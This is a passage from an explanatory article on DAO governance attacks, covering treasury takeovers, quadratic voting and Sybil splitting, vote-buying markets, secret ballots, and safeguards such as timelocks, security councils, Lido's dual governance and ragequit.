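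Bribery could in principle be cheaper than buying tokens. A delegate may control many votes while owning few tokens, and so has little to lose if their price falls. But most delegates are well known, at least by a pseudonym, and would risk their reputations and future income by accepting a bribe. Attackers could also rent the votes attached to other people's tokens through Paladin Lending, which doesn't require collateral. When Feichtinger and colleagues examined the service, it had too few tokens available for an attack that relied on rented votes alone.

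Build Finance, which an attacker took over in 2022, is a precedent for Token of Power. Feichtinger and colleagues cite it as a case where an attacker used the power to create governance tokens to empty the pools in which people traded them. A DAO with almost nothing in its treasury can therefore still be worth attacking if a vote can create tokens and a pool holds ether that they can be traded for.

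The best-documented of the earlier cases is Indexed Finance, a service for managing portfolios of tokens. Interest in it declined after a hack in October 2021, but its timelock contract still held assets. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, on 16 November 2023 someone bought its token, NDX, proposed to take over the timelock, voted in favour and sold the tokens, all within ten hours. By selling before the vote ended, the attacker avoided any fall in price that a successful theft would cause. The rules would then have let anyone cancel the proposal, but nobody did. One of the founders appealed for help, and holders narrowly voted the proposal down.

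Members feared another attempt, so they proposed to hand the timelock to a contract that nobody controlled, which would have locked the assets permanently. On 22 November a different address made a second takeover proposal with more NDX than the first attacker had bought, and the other holders couldn't outvote it. But the members' proposal was a day older and would run first, and the second attacker had bought too late to have a majority in that vote.

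The members could now threaten to burn the treasury, reducing the value at stake to zero. The two sides negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew the proposal in return for about $10,000. Bennett and colleagues write that the members burned the treasury, but in Feichtinger and colleagues' more detailed account they only threatened to. The members later gave control of the timelock to a multisig of former contributors. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the DAO's first escape to luck, because the attacker had bought slightly too few tokens.

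### Does the same arithmetic apply to large DAOs?

Most of the victims were small or neglected. Synthetify's DAO was inactive, Indexed Finance had lost most of its following, and Token of Power had very few tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues also found that smaller DAOs tended to be more at risk. But BONK had a market value of hundreds of millions of dollars, and Term Finance was a working business with millions in deposits. Both had active users but almost no active voters, and their settings made low turnout dangerous. Rekt suggests that 800 other DAOs on BonkDAO's platform have the same 1% quorum, but each DAO chooses its own settings, so the number with a similar weakness is unknown.

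Bennett and colleagues calculated the cost of matching all the votes cast in five large DAOs, averaged over the ten most recent proposals as of April 2026. Arbitrum and ZKsync are networks that process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum.

| DAO | Cost of matching all votes cast |
|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million |
| Compound | $11.6 million |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million |
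| Uniswap | $302.6 million |

The figure for ENS is only a little more than twice what the BonkDAO attacker spent. But these estimates use market prices, and buying so many tokens would drive the price up. Bennett and colleagues add that a visible attack might bring out more voters. On the other hand, the cost could be lower if some of the usual voters missed the proposal or thought it was routine.

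The treasury's value to an attacker depends heavily on whether they could sell the DAO's own tokens after taking them. Feichtinger and colleagues' data for March 2024 imply that the ENS and Uniswap treasuries were each worth about seven times the votes cast in an average ballot. Excluding the DAOs' own tokens, the ENS treasury was worth only about 0.3 times those votes, and Uniswap's was worth nothing. Feichtinger and colleagues consider the figures that exclude these tokens more important because they expect the token's price to collapse after an attack.

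Relying on that is risky, since BonkDAO's attacker took only BONK and the price fell modestly at first. But the attacker had to find buyers for only about 5% of all BONK. Uniswap's own addresses held 43% of its tokens in late 2022, and nobody could sell that many for anything near the market price. Taking over Uniswap for its treasury therefore looks much less attractive than it does from the sevenfold ratio alone. But Uniswap's votes also control the exchange's contracts, which could be worth more to an attacker than the tokens.

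Holders who already have enough votes don't need to buy any. Feichtinger and colleagues calculate that holders of a majority of the delegated votes could gain by dividing the treasury among themselves if its assets, excluding the DAO's own tokens, are worth more than half as much as all the delegated tokens. In early 2024, Ampleforth's assets were worth about five times as much as its delegated tokens, far above this threshold, and Gitcoin's were worth 41% as much, approaching it. The survey found no case in which a majority had divided a treasury this way. At DigixDAO, where the treasury's ether was worth more than all the governance tokens, holders voted to close the DAO and share the ether among all holders in proportion to their tokens.

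## Can a different voting rule stop money from becoming power?

The BonkDAO attacker could buy control because every additional token brought another vote. If votes grew more slowly than holdings, a rich buyer would need much more money to outvote many small holders. Quadratic voting, the best-known rule of this kind, makes votes grow with the square root of the tokens committed. A holder who commits 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes, only ten times as many as one who commits 100 tokens.

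### The case for quadratic voting

Economists proposed quadratic voting to solve a different problem, which is that majority rule ignores how much people care about a question. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) imagine a community that votes on many questions. Each member gets "voice credits", for instance in equal shares, to spend on any question. One vote costs one credit, two votes cost four, and *v* votes cost *v*². Credits spent on one question can't be used on another.

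Suppose a voter would gain *g* credits' worth of benefit if their side won, and believes that each additional vote raises the chance of winning by *p*. The expected benefit of *v* votes is *pgv*, so each additional vote is worth *pg*. The cost is *v*², so an additional vote costs about 2*v*. The voter keeps buying until the two are equal, at

*v* = *pg*/2.

The number of votes each person buys is therefore proportional to how much they care. Suppose a proposal would leave six people worse off by the equivalent of 10 credits each and four people better off by 30 each. Under majority rule it fails, although the total gain of 120 is twice the total loss. Under quadratic voting each supporter buys three times as many votes as each opponent, so the proposal passes by two to one.

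Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price works this way for every set of preferences. If the price of votes is nearly constant, the person who cares most buys enough to decide the outcome alone. If it rises very steeply, everyone buys about one vote, as in an ordinary election.

The proof assumes that *p* is the same for all voters. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) found that this isn't strictly true when voters act strategically, but that the results still approach the best possible as the number of voters grows. Lalley and Weyl's 2018 article describes uses in politics and corporate governance as "far more speculative" and advises against them until people have tried the method on a smaller scale.

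The argument also works only if each person has just one account. Lalley and Weyl's model starts with a fixed list of voters. A blockchain has no such list, so one person can pose as many by opening many accounts (a Sybil attack). Bennett and colleagues write that Lalley and Weyl warned against high-stakes use without identity checks, but the warning in the 2018 article is about the lack of experience and doesn't mention identity.

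A DAO that takes the square root of each token balance also drops part of the original scheme, because holders keep their tokens after voting. A large holder can therefore use its full weight on every proposal, including those it hardly cares about. The votes then reflect how much people own, on a compressed scale, and are a poor measure of how strongly they feel.

### What happens when a holder splits their tokens

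Bennett and colleagues prove that under any voting rule based only on wallet balances, power grows at least in proportion to wealth. Let *f*(*w*) be the number of votes that a wallet with *w* tokens gets. Some balance *m* must carry votes, or nobody could vote. Let *c* be the cost, in tokens, of filling one more wallet and voting from it.

Someone with a budget of *A* tokens can fill *A*/(*m* + *c*) such wallets, rounded down to a whole number. Each has *f*(*m*) votes. If the budget covers at least one wallet, rounding down loses less than half of the quotient, so the total is at least

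*A* × *f*(*m*) / (2(*m* + *c*)).

Everything except *A* is fixed, so this minimum doubles when the budget doubles. Treating large balances more harshly makes no difference, because the attacker never has one. A required minimum balance can make *m* larger and higher network fees can make *c* larger, but the minimum is still proportional to *A*. A one-off cost, such as writing a program to split the tokens, only reduces *A* by a fixed amount.

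For quadratic voting, the best split is easy to find. With *w* tokens in each wallet, the attacker can afford *A*/(*w* + *c*) wallets and gets *A*√*w*/(*w* + *c*) votes. This is largest when *w* = *c*, which gives

*A*/(2√*c*).

With 10,000 tokens and *c* = 1, a holder gets the most votes by putting one token in each wallet and spending one more per wallet on fees. That makes 5,000 wallets and 5,000 votes, compared with 100 votes from a single wallet.

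If a thousand small holders with ten tokens each oppose this whale, each pays one token in fees and gets √9 = 3 votes, for a total of 3,000. They would easily defeat a whale who used one wallet, but they lose to one who splits the tokens across wallets, although both sides own the same number of tokens. If the small holders split their tokens too, each gets five votes and the two sides tie at 5,000. One vote per token would also produce a tie, but here everyone has spent half their tokens on fees.

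Higher fees don't help much, since quadrupling *c* only halves the whale's votes. To keep this whale from gaining votes by splitting its tokens between even two wallets, the fee would have to be a third of its holdings, or about 3,333 tokens. Nobody with fewer tokens could then vote. A fee that rose with each additional wallet could work, but the DAO would have to know which wallets belonged to the same person.

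### Fifty real votes under other rules

Bennett and colleagues used 50 recent proposals from five large DAOs to estimate what it would cost to match all the votes cast. They then recalculated the cost for the same votes under several rules that favour small balances, assuming an attacker who splits tokens across wallets and pays the network fees. At Uniswap, the average cost fell from about $303 million under one vote per token to about $75,000 under quadratic voting.

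| DAO | Quadratic voting | Reduction from one vote per token | Logarithm of balance | Fourth root of balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $6,600 | 1,472 times | $3,300 | $149 |
| Compound | $6,400 | 1,820 times | $2,400 | $97 |
| ZKsync | $34,700 | 1,172 times | $1,700 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $24,000 | 3,006 times | $4,300 | $970 |
| Uniswap | $74,900 | 4,039 times | $4,900 | $1,300 |

Voting rules meant to limit whales more strictly generally make the attack cheaper, because they take more votes from honest holders who keep their tokens in one wallet. An attacker who held the $75,000 of Uniswap tokens in one wallet, instead of splitting them across many, would have had only about 1/259 of the votes needed.

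These figures assume that honest voters keep their tokens where they are and that no additional voters oppose the attack. If everybody split their tokens equally well, the attacker would again need about as many tokens as the other voters had. Bennett and colleagues think the discount is too large for extra turnout to matter much.

The calculation may also underestimate the cost of the attack because it uses the votes at each voting address, and a delegate's address can carry tokens from thousands of holders. A DAO could instead take the square root of each holder's balance and then add up the results for the delegate. This would give honest voters more votes, though the theorem would still apply.

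### One credential per person

Proof of personhood is meant to give each person exactly one credential. Bennett and colleagues discuss three examples: Worldcoin uses biometric scans, BrightID examines who knows whom, and Gitcoin Passport collects "stamps" from other services as evidence that an account belongs to a real person. If each wallet needs a credential and nobody can get a second one, splitting tokens across wallets no longer works, and quadratic voting works as its supporters intend.

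Voting systems that check identity have to balance privacy, openness and resistance to fraud. Some people can't or won't enrol if they have to provide biometric scans or identity documents. At Goldfinch, which checks its voters' identities, less than 1% of outstanding tokens were registered to vote. Looser checks let in more people but make it easier for one person to collect several credentials.

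If credentials can be bought, they only add to the cost of each wallet. Suppose the whale with 10,000 tokens can buy credentials for 100 tokens each. Its best strategy is to spend half its tokens on 50 credentials and put 100 tokens in each wallet, which the formula puts at 10,000/(2 × 10) = 500 votes. That is far fewer than 5,000, but still five times the 100 votes an honest holder of 10,000 tokens would get. The whale's power would stop growing in proportion to its wealth only when it ran out of people willing to sell.

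Bennett and colleagues warn that attackers can farm stamps or buy credentials "at secondary-market prices well below the governance payoff". They conclude that proof of personhood works only if buying enough credentials costs more than the attacker would gain. But they don't give prices or the share of existing credentials that are false, so it is unclear how much protection current systems provide.

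That condition is hard to meet when turnout is low. In Falk and colleagues' data, an average of 72 addresses voted on each Compound proposal. If Compound gave each verified person one vote and 72 people opposed a proposal, 73 credentials would be enough to win, unless the quorum was higher. An attacker who stood to gain $1 million could pay up to about $13,700 for each without losing money.

Bennett and colleagues therefore prefer to combine credentials with token votes. A proposal might need both enough token votes and approval from a minimum number of verified people. They also suggest two chambers with different voting rules, so that an attacker who fooled one would still have to win the other.

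### Locked tokens and waiting periods

Another rule makes votes depend on how long someone has held or locked up their tokens. At Curve, a token locked for longer carries more votes. The DAO 1Hive uses conviction voting, in which support for a proposal grows the longer tokens stay committed to it. Splitting tokens across accounts brings no advantage if votes remain proportional to the number of tokens, but a rich holder still has more votes than a poor one.

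Locking tokens so that attackers can't sell them early helps only if the attackers would lose more on the locked tokens than they gain from the attack. Even if BonkDAO had locked its attacker's $4.4 million of tokens forever, taking $20 million of BONK would have been profitable unless BONK's price fell by more than 78%.

Waiting periods stop attackers who are in a hurry, but Bennett and colleagues point out that a patient attacker can fund thousands of wallets months in advance. Refundable deposits tie up the attacker's money only temporarily. A DAO could confiscate the deposits of fake voters, but finding out which voters are fake would again require identity checks.

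Locking can also encourage people to sell their votes, because holders who can't sell their tokens can still earn money from the votes. At Curve and Balancer, those votes direct valuable rewards to particular trading pools. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) puts the market for votes at Curve at more than $250 million. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* (Colebrander and Nave) reports that a similar marketplace called Hidden Hand had handled $35 million in payments, openly called bribes. Voters could let Hidden Hand cast their votes for whoever paid most, for a 4% fee.

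### Changing how people delegate

Delegation could in principle let small holders combine their votes into a strong bloc. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) proves that delegation makes a DAO less centralized when many holders are inactive. The proof treats everyone who doesn't vote as one large bloc, because they share a lack of interest in the result, so moving tokens from this bloc to a delegate makes the largest bloc smaller. But Pahari and colleagues measured the votes that people could actually use and found that delegation often concentrated them. Both findings can be true, because delegation can bring idle tokens into use and still give most of them to a few people.

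The way token holders find delegates may be part of the problem. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) examined Tally, a website where members of many DAOs choose delegates. Tally sorted delegates by the votes they already had, by the number of people who had delegated to them, or at random. The first two orders put the most powerful delegates at the top, where they were likely to attract more votes.

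Messias and Ide used language models to identify what participants in 14 DAO forums cared about. Where they could link forum names to blockchain addresses, they compared participants' interests with their delegates' records and found that the two often differed. They suggest recommending delegates by shared interests, much as the German website Wahl-O-Mat matches voters with parties. But most forum users had posted only once, so their stated interests may be a poor guide, and people who post on forums are unusual among token holders.

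A stricter reform would cap the number of votes any delegate can cast. But a cap also depends on the balance at each address, so the same splitting defeats it. Without identity checks, a delegate can open a second address and ask supporters to divide their tokens between the two.

Event Horizon, a service for DAO voters, separates votes from tokens more completely. Token holders who don't want to vote lend it their voting power for a return of about 15%, funded by incentives from the blockchain network Optimism. The holders of about 200 membership passes then decide how to use all the lent votes, with one vote per pass. This gives people without much money real influence, but someone could also gain influence by buying enough passes. If only 20 pass holders vote, 11 of them can control all the lent votes. Colebrander and Nave report that a team of four ran the service and said it had safeguards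 against people holding several passes.

### Betting on the result

Futarchy replaces voting with bets on what a proposal would do. MetaDAO, which runs such markets for itself and other DAOs, opens two markets in a DAO's token whenever someone makes a proposal. Trades in the first market count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the second count only if it fails. If the token has a higher price in the first market, the proposal passes, and traders in the second get their money back.

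Rich traders can still move the result, but they should lose money if they push it in the wrong direction. Suppose a proposal would give an insider $1 million and reduce the token's value from $1.00 to $0.97. To pass it, the insider has to push the price in the "pass" market above $1.00 by buying tokens for more than they will be worth. If the insider overpays by two cents on average, the loss is only $2,000 if they have to buy 100,000 tokens, but $1 million if other traders are ready to sell 50 million, which cancels the insider's gain. The protection therefore depends on how much money other traders are willing to commit.

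MetaDAO's markets have often been worryingly small. Colebrander and Nave write that a single large trader could easily change the result when few others were trading, and that prices had jumped irregularly during past proposals. They don't report how many decisions this changed, so MetaDAO's record is better evidence that thin markets are risky than of how much capture occurred. The markets also shut out members who lack money or trading skill.

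MetaDAO settles the bets as soon as the decision is made, so traders are rewarded for predicting the market price, whether or not the policy later succeeds. Butter, a service that uses similar markets to award grants, waits until it can measure what the funded projects have achieved. That gives traders a better reason to care about real results, but they have to wait longer for their money, and a grant applicant could still bribe them.

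### Why real people sell their votes

Verifying identity confirms that a voter is a real person with one account, but not why they voted as they did. A real person can still take a bribe, and can do so without giving the buyer their credential.

Small voters may sell their votes for very little. Suppose a holder has $100 worth of tokens, and a harmful proposal would halve their value. If the holder's vote has a one in a thousand chance of changing the result, voting for the proposal costs them five cents on average, so they gain by accepting a ten-cent bribe. An attacker could buy the votes of 10,000 such holders for $1,000, and if the proposal passed, the holders would lose $500,000 in total. Feichtinger and colleagues credit this argument to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. It applies at least as strongly to a DAO that gives each verified person one vote, because spreading power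 widely leaves each voter with little influence.

Vote buying can look legitimate. In April 2022, a hacker took $80 million from lending pools run by Tribe DAO. Its members voted to compensate the victims, then narrowly reversed the decision after the core team raised legal concerns. Two of the victims, the projects Olympus and Frax, had lost about $21 million between them. Colebrander and Nave report that the two projects publicly offered TRIBE holders about ten cents per token, or more than $9 million in total, to support full repayment. That September, the DAO voted to repay everyone. Many people thought this was the right outcome, but the victims who organized the campaign were the ones who could afford to pay for it.

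### LobbyFi at Arbitrum

LobbyFi turned such deals into a regular market. Token holders delegate their votes to it, keep their tokens, and receive a share of what buyers pay. A buyer can purchase all the delegated votes at a fixed price, or the two sides of a vote can bid against each other. If the bids are too low, LobbyFi abstains. Abstentions count towards the quorum, so even unsold votes help a proposal reach it.

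In April 2025, someone paid 5 ether, about $10,000, to use 19.3 million votes at Arbitrum. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* valued the tokens behind those votes at more than $6.5 million, so the buyer paid about 0.15% of what the tokens were worth. The votes went to Joseph Schiarizzi, a candidate for an oversight committee that would pay its new member nearly $100,000 over a year. According to a participant in the forum thread *DAO Discussion*, the votes lifted him into the top five of 12 candidates, but only the top three won seats.

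LobbyFi's influence on ordinary proposals was also limited. Breckenridge and colleagues put its share at 8–14% of the votes on major Arbitrum proposals. Colebrander and Nave estimated that an attacker would need about 200 million votes to be reasonably sure of passing a harmful proposal. Vote-buying services and lenders together could supply around 75 million. A bloc of 19 million votes could still decide a close proposal, and the same service would be more dangerous in a DAO with lower turnout.

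LobbyFi also said it would not sell votes on proposals it considered harmful and would vote against them by default. Colebrander and Nave consider this an important protection, but it meant that Arbitrum's members were relying on the judgement of the company that sold the votes.

Most participants in the forum thread opposed a ban because buyers and sellers could make private deals that would be harder to detect. One group proposed limiting how many votes a voter could give a single candidate, such as 10 million. The limit would have worked in that election because LobbyFi's votes were at one address. But two addresses with 10 million votes each could still have given the candidate all 20 million.

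Arbitrum had a rule that candidates who voted for themselves should also support others equally. Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures* argued that vote-buying services had made the rule "impossible to enforce appropriately", since a candidate could send money to a new address and buy votes from there. The rule had mostly restrained candidates who were willing to follow it, and members approved Entropy's proposal to drop it.

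Later that year, the security firm blockful tested vote buying in a more important election. It bought LobbyFi's votes for 1.4 ether and used them to support its own candidacy for Arbitrum's Security Council, a group of 12 key holders with emergency powers. blockful's *Governance Security* announced the purchase within minutes. Delegates who had not yet voted then pushed the firm out of the top six, and it failed to win a seat. Entropy accused blockful of endangering Arbitrum's reputation to create demand for its own research. blockful replied that it had raised the risk privately months earlier, without result.

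The delegates' defence worked, but they knew about the purchase, had votes in reserve and still had time to use them. A real attacker could have bought the votes at the last minute. blockful later estimated that a guaranteed seat would require about 30 million tokens, then worth $8.5 million, which is far more than 1.4 ether. LobbyFi's votes alone were therefore not enough against attentive delegates.

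According to Goverland's record of a later election, AGV, Arbitrum's fund for video games, proposed holding a second vote whenever purchased votes had decided who won a council seat. This is a sensible response to an open market like LobbyFi, where everyone can see which votes were for sale, but it can't help with a bribe that nobody knows about.

### Dark DAOs

A "Dark DAO" is a proposed system for buying votes in secret, using a program that pays people only if they vote as instructed. Austgen and colleagues use the term more broadly for any DAO that corrupts the credentials of an identity system. That would include a scheme in which verified people rent out their proof of personhood.

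Austgen and colleagues built the first working prototype of a secret vote-buying program for DAOs on Ethereum. It runs on the Oasis Sapphire blockchain, whose computers use special chips to keep a program's data hidden even from the machines' owners. The program can check that a voter has done what the buyer wanted without revealing who took part. Voters don't have to trust the buyer to pay, and other members of the DAO may never learn that anyone bought votes. A simpler version is easier to use but hides less.

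In 2023 Austgen and colleagues did not consider Dark DAOs an immediate threat, because most DAOs were so centralized that a briber needed to approach only a few large voters. If voting power were spread among thousands of people, a briber would have to reach many of them, and an automated system such as a Dark DAO would be much more useful. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no active Dark DAO in 2024, and Colebrander and Nave later found no sign of one at Arbitrum. But Dark DAOs are designed to avoid detection, so failing to find one is weaker evidence than failing to find an open market would be.

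### What a secret ballot can hide

In an ordinary election, people who sell their votes can take the money and then vote as they like, because the buyer can't see their ballots. DAO votes are usually public. Fábrega and colleagues point out that this lets a smart contract check each vote and pay for it automatically, as the marketplace Votium does.

Many DAOs can use "shielded" voting on Snapshot, which hides votes until voting closes and then publishes them. This stops people from following the early leaders, but a briber can still check the published votes before paying. Shielding may also make it harder to defend against a suspicious proposal, since members can't see that it is winning. Entropy found that Arbitrum's voters cast 51% of votes in the last 24 hours of shielded elections, compared with 42% in public ones, though it thought a change in the voting schedule might explain part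 of the difference.

Keeping votes secret permanently would be better protection, but it works less well when votes have different weights, because the totals can reveal how each person voted. Suppose four people have 50, 30, 7 and 4 votes, and the DAO publishes only the totals, 54 in favour and 37 against. The person with 50 must have voted in favour, because the other side has only 37. The remaining 4 votes in favour must have come from the person with 4, so the people with 30 and 7 voted against.

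Breckenridge and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning on 3,844 proposals from 31 DAOs. They treated the votes as secret, tried to work them out from the totals, and checked the answers against the public record. They recovered a significant share of the votes. Large voters were easy to identify. Token balances helped with the rest because they often have 18 decimal places, so usually only one combination of voters adds up to the exact total.

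They propose adding a small random amount to the published vote totals while still reporting the correct winner. They calculated the lowest bribe that would give an attacker a chosen chance of success. Where at least five voters would have had to switch sides to change the result, the random amounts made bribery about 4.1 times as expensive on average. In most real cases, fewer than five voters could have changed the result, and the method helped much less because a large holder's vote is hard to hide when it decides the outcome.

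A briber can also ask voters for proof of how they voted, so a good system has to make that proof worthless. *Kite* (2025), a design for private delegation, doesn't do this. It explains that the usual methods hide which public key belongs to a voter, but a DAO ties voting power to public keys. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) describes a system that seals each delegation until voting ends and lets voters secretly replace a choice they have already shown to a briber. It proves that the briber can't tell whether a voter has replaced a choice, but lists other attacks that sealing can't prevent.

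Secrecy also has a drawback for honest members, because people who delegate their votes need to know how their delegate used them. *Kite* can make a delegate's votes either public or completely private. Public votes let supporters hold the delegate to account, but they also let a briber check how the delegate voted. Even complete secrecy leaves one kind of bribe possible, a promise to pay every token holder if the proposal passes, because a DAO can't hide the result from its own members.

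## Can delays, vetoes and exit rights hold a majority back?

A DAO that can't stop wealthy actors from winning its votes can still limit what they take when they win. It can delay the decision, give someone the power to cancel it, let the losing voters leave with their money, or keep some assets out of reach of any vote.

### When a delay helps

A timelock gives people time to react, but their options depend on whose money is at risk. Depositors in a lending service can withdraw before a harmful change takes effect. Token holders usually can't withdraw their share of a treasury, so once a proposal to drain it has passed, they can only sell their tokens or find someone with the power to cancel the proposal. A timelock alone would probably have given BonkDAO's members a few days' notice without preventing their loss.

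Blockaid recommends a delay between passing a proposal and executing it, and an emergency power to cancel or pause. BonkDAO and Token of Power had no such delay, and they suffered nearly all the losses in the takeovers Blockaid counted in summer 2026. But even a long delay fails if nobody is watching, which is how Term Finance's attacker got through a veto period of about a week.

### Who can cancel a decision?

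In March 2026, someone spent about $1,800 on MFAM, the token that governs the lending service Moonwell on the Moonriver blockchain, and proposed to take over contracts holding about $1 million. According to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack*, holders could outvote the attacker, or the signers of an emergency multisig, the "Break Glass Guardian", could override the vote. DL News reported that 68% of the votes were against the proposal the day before voting closed, but the security firm blockful warned that the attacker might have more MFAM in other wallets. Holders couldn't buy more votes in response because Moonwell had taken its balance snapshot when voting began, a rule that also keeps out borrowed votes.

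blockful preferred the multisig. MEXC reports that two of its three key holders can bypass the timelock and move control of the contracts to another address. This would defeat the attacker even if the proposal passed, but the same two people could override an honest vote just as easily.

ENS gave its security council much less power. alextnetto.eth, in *[EP 5.13] [Executable] Security Council*, warned that an attacker who bought enough ENS tokens to take the treasury could sometimes have made up to three times their money. As a stopgap, ENS had 3.8 million tokens delegated to a contract that can only vote against proposals. The new council's only power was to cancel proposals during the two-day timelock. A thief with all its keys couldn't take money, but could cancel every proposal, including one to remove the council. The council's contract therefore lets anyone end its power after two years,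 without a vote.

If a vote can dismiss the council, an attacker with a majority can remove it and then take the treasury, but if the council can block its own dismissal, members can't get rid of a corrupt one. The time limit is a way around this problem. Elections don't solve it, because the council is supposed to restrain the voters who choose it, and blockful's experiment at Arbitrum showed that votes for a council seat were for sale.

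Council members also have to judge motives. The ENS council's mandate covers proposals with "malicious intent" and proposals whose supporters have a direct financial incentive to vote against the DAO's interests. Tribe DAO's vote to repay the victims of a hack would have been hard to judge under these rules, because the victims had offered voters money but many people thought the result was right.

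Drift, a large exchange on the Solana blockchain, gave its Security Council administrative powers that went well beyond a veto. According to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist*, attackers tricked council members into signing transactions that looked routine but authorized changes to the exchange. Solana lets such transactions stay valid until someone uses them. On 27 March 2026, Drift reorganized the council so that two of its five members could act without delay. On 1 April, the attackers used the signatures to get a worthless token accepted as collateral and raise the withdrawal limits. They then took about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes.

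SecurityWeek reports that Drift's attackers had gained control of an administrative key five hours earlier. A timelock could have exposed the transfer before it took effect, but someone would still have had to notice it and be able to cancel it. Drift's loss was about 13 times the total for the seven takeovers Blockaid counted that summer. At ENS, a thief who stole the council's keys could have paralysed the DAO for up to two years, but couldn't have used them to empty its treasury.

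Temporary powers also tend to last. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) compare emergency powers in DAOs with states of emergency, which governments may renew repeatedly, as Israel has done since 1948. Compound's token holders have already renewed their multisig's power to cancel proposals. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification and research plan for the Cardano blockchain's voting system, still lists as an open question how voters should ratify or reverse emergency actions after a crisis.

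### Lido's veto for depositors

Lido's customers receive a token called stETH for the ether they deposit. Holders of LDO, the governance token, can upgrade the contracts that control this ether, while stETH holders bear much of the risk and have no vote. An ordinary timelock of a few days wouldn't protect them, because Ethereum limits how quickly validators can leave. Lido's *Dual Governance* explains that a mass withdrawal could take weeks or months. Since July 2025, stETH holders have therefore been able to lengthen the delay themselves.

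Lido DAO's *LIP-28* delays proposals by at least three days after LDO holders approve them. Holders of stETH can object by depositing their tokens in an escrow contract. Once the deposits reach 1% of all stETH, the delay becomes at least five days, and it grows with further deposits to a maximum of 45 days at 10%. If it grows evenly, deposits of 5.5% produce a delay of 25 days. LDO holders can cancel the proposal during the delay, and the objectors can then take their tokens back.

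If the deposits reach 10%, Lido enters a "rage quit". No proposal can take effect until everyone in the escrow has exchanged their stETH for ether. Objectors with less than 10% can delay a proposal but can't block it. Lido's user guide describes a cooldown period after the delay, when pending proposals can go ahead even if opposition is still above 1%.

This veto also depends on wealth. Lido held roughly nine million ether when the system started, so even the 1% threshold required about 90,000 ether. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* also warns that in a rage quit, objectors' withdrawal claims stay locked in the escrow for 60 to 180 days. People who join the ordinary withdrawal queue without objecting avoid that lock, so each depositor has a reason to leave the objecting to others.

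Lido DAO supported the design with audits and simulations, which suggested that it would hold up well if stETH holders reacted in time. In the Snapshot vote on the final plan, 108 voters cast 50.9 million LDO, about 5% of the supply.

Nine days after launch, an anonymous researcher reported a serious flaw. According to *[Security Disclosure] DG weakness reported through Immunefi (funds not at risk)*, anyone could have repeatedly prolonged a rage quit, which would have kept objectors from collecting their ether and stopped the DAO from carrying out decisions. Nobody exploited the flaw, but a safe repair took two months. On 12 September 2025, nikita.p announced in the same thread that the repair was live.

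In the meantime, depositors relied on a seven-member emergency committee. Any four members can stop approved proposals from taking effect. After that, any five can carry out the blocked proposals or switch dual governance off, which returns full control to LDO holders. Three members work on Lido and four come from outside security organizations, so neither group can switch dual governance off alone. For the two months until the repair, the committee stood ready to step in as soon as objections reached 1%, and the depositors' veto would have worked only as far as the committee allowed.

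The committee's powers were due to expire on 20 June 2026. *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed keeping them until June 2027, partly because AI tools were finding more flaws in contracts that had already passed audits. The proposal acknowledged that the committee itself had to be trusted, and included a commitment to reconsider before the new deadline whether it was necessary.

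### Leaving with a share of the treasury

Lido's depositors take out money they put in. In some DAOs, members can also take their share of the treasury, a right known as ragequit. Moloch, a DAO that gives grants to Ethereum developers, introduced it in 2019. If a treasury holds *T* and there are *S* tokens, a member who gives up *s* tokens receives

*T* × *s*/*S*.

Mara's hypothetical DAO has 10,000 tokens and 1,000 ether, so each token's share of the treasury, called its book value, is 0.1 ether. Suppose Mara, who holds 600 tokens, passes a proposal to take everything, and members have time to ragequit, or leave with their share, before it takes effect. If everyone else leaves, they take 940 ether and Mara gets 60, which is her own share. But if only the opponents, who hold 350 tokens, leave, they take 35 ether and Mara gets the other 965. Ragequit protects members who notice the danger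 and act in time.

The same right attracts outsiders when tokens trade below book value. If Mara's tokens cost 0.06 ether each, a trader can buy 1,000 of them for 60 ether and leave with 100. The remaining members still have 0.1 ether per token, but the DAO has less money for plans that its funders may have wanted carried out. Moloch avoided such raids by making its shares non-transferable, which a DAO with a tradable token can't do.

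Nouns DAO split in September 2023. It auctions one digital character a day, puts the proceeds in its treasury and gives owners one vote per character. Its members worried that a majority might seize the treasury, so they adopted a right to split. Owners of 20% of the characters could form a new DAO with a proportional share of the assets and then cash out. By the time of the split, the characters were selling for less than their book value, and some owners also thought the DAO was wasting money on promotional projects.

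Owners of more than half of the characters joined the split and took about $27 million. Many were traders who had bought below book value. As its designers had promised, the code let people who disagreed with the DAO's spending leave with their full share without asking permission. But the members had designed this safeguard for a minority, and a majority used it to take more than half of the treasury.

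Aragon, a project that makes software for DAOs, had no automatic exit right. A Swiss association held its treasury, worth about $200 million, and had promised to hand it over to a DAO of token holders. The token traded below book value, and investors, including the firm Arca, bought it and pressed for changes such as token buybacks. In May 2023 the association stopped the handover, saying it was under a coordinated attack. Arca rejected that description. In November the association announced it would dissolve and offered holders about 86,000 ether for their tokens.

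The investors got much of what they wanted without winning a binding vote. With ragequit, they wouldn't have needed a campaign. Their pressure also helped small holders, who could exchange an undervalued token for ether, but it ended Aragon's plan to put the whole treasury under a DAO's control. A DAO's treasury is therefore a target whenever it is worth more than the DAO's tokens, even without ragequit, as DigixDAO's members had shown when they voted to divide their treasury.

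### Two chambers with different voters

Optimism, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, adopted a version of the two-chamber design that Bennett and colleagues suggest. Holders of its OP token form the Token House, while members of the Citizens' House have one vote each. Someone who bought a majority of OP could win in the Token House but would gain no votes in the Citizens' House, which by 2024 could veto software upgrades that token holders had approved.

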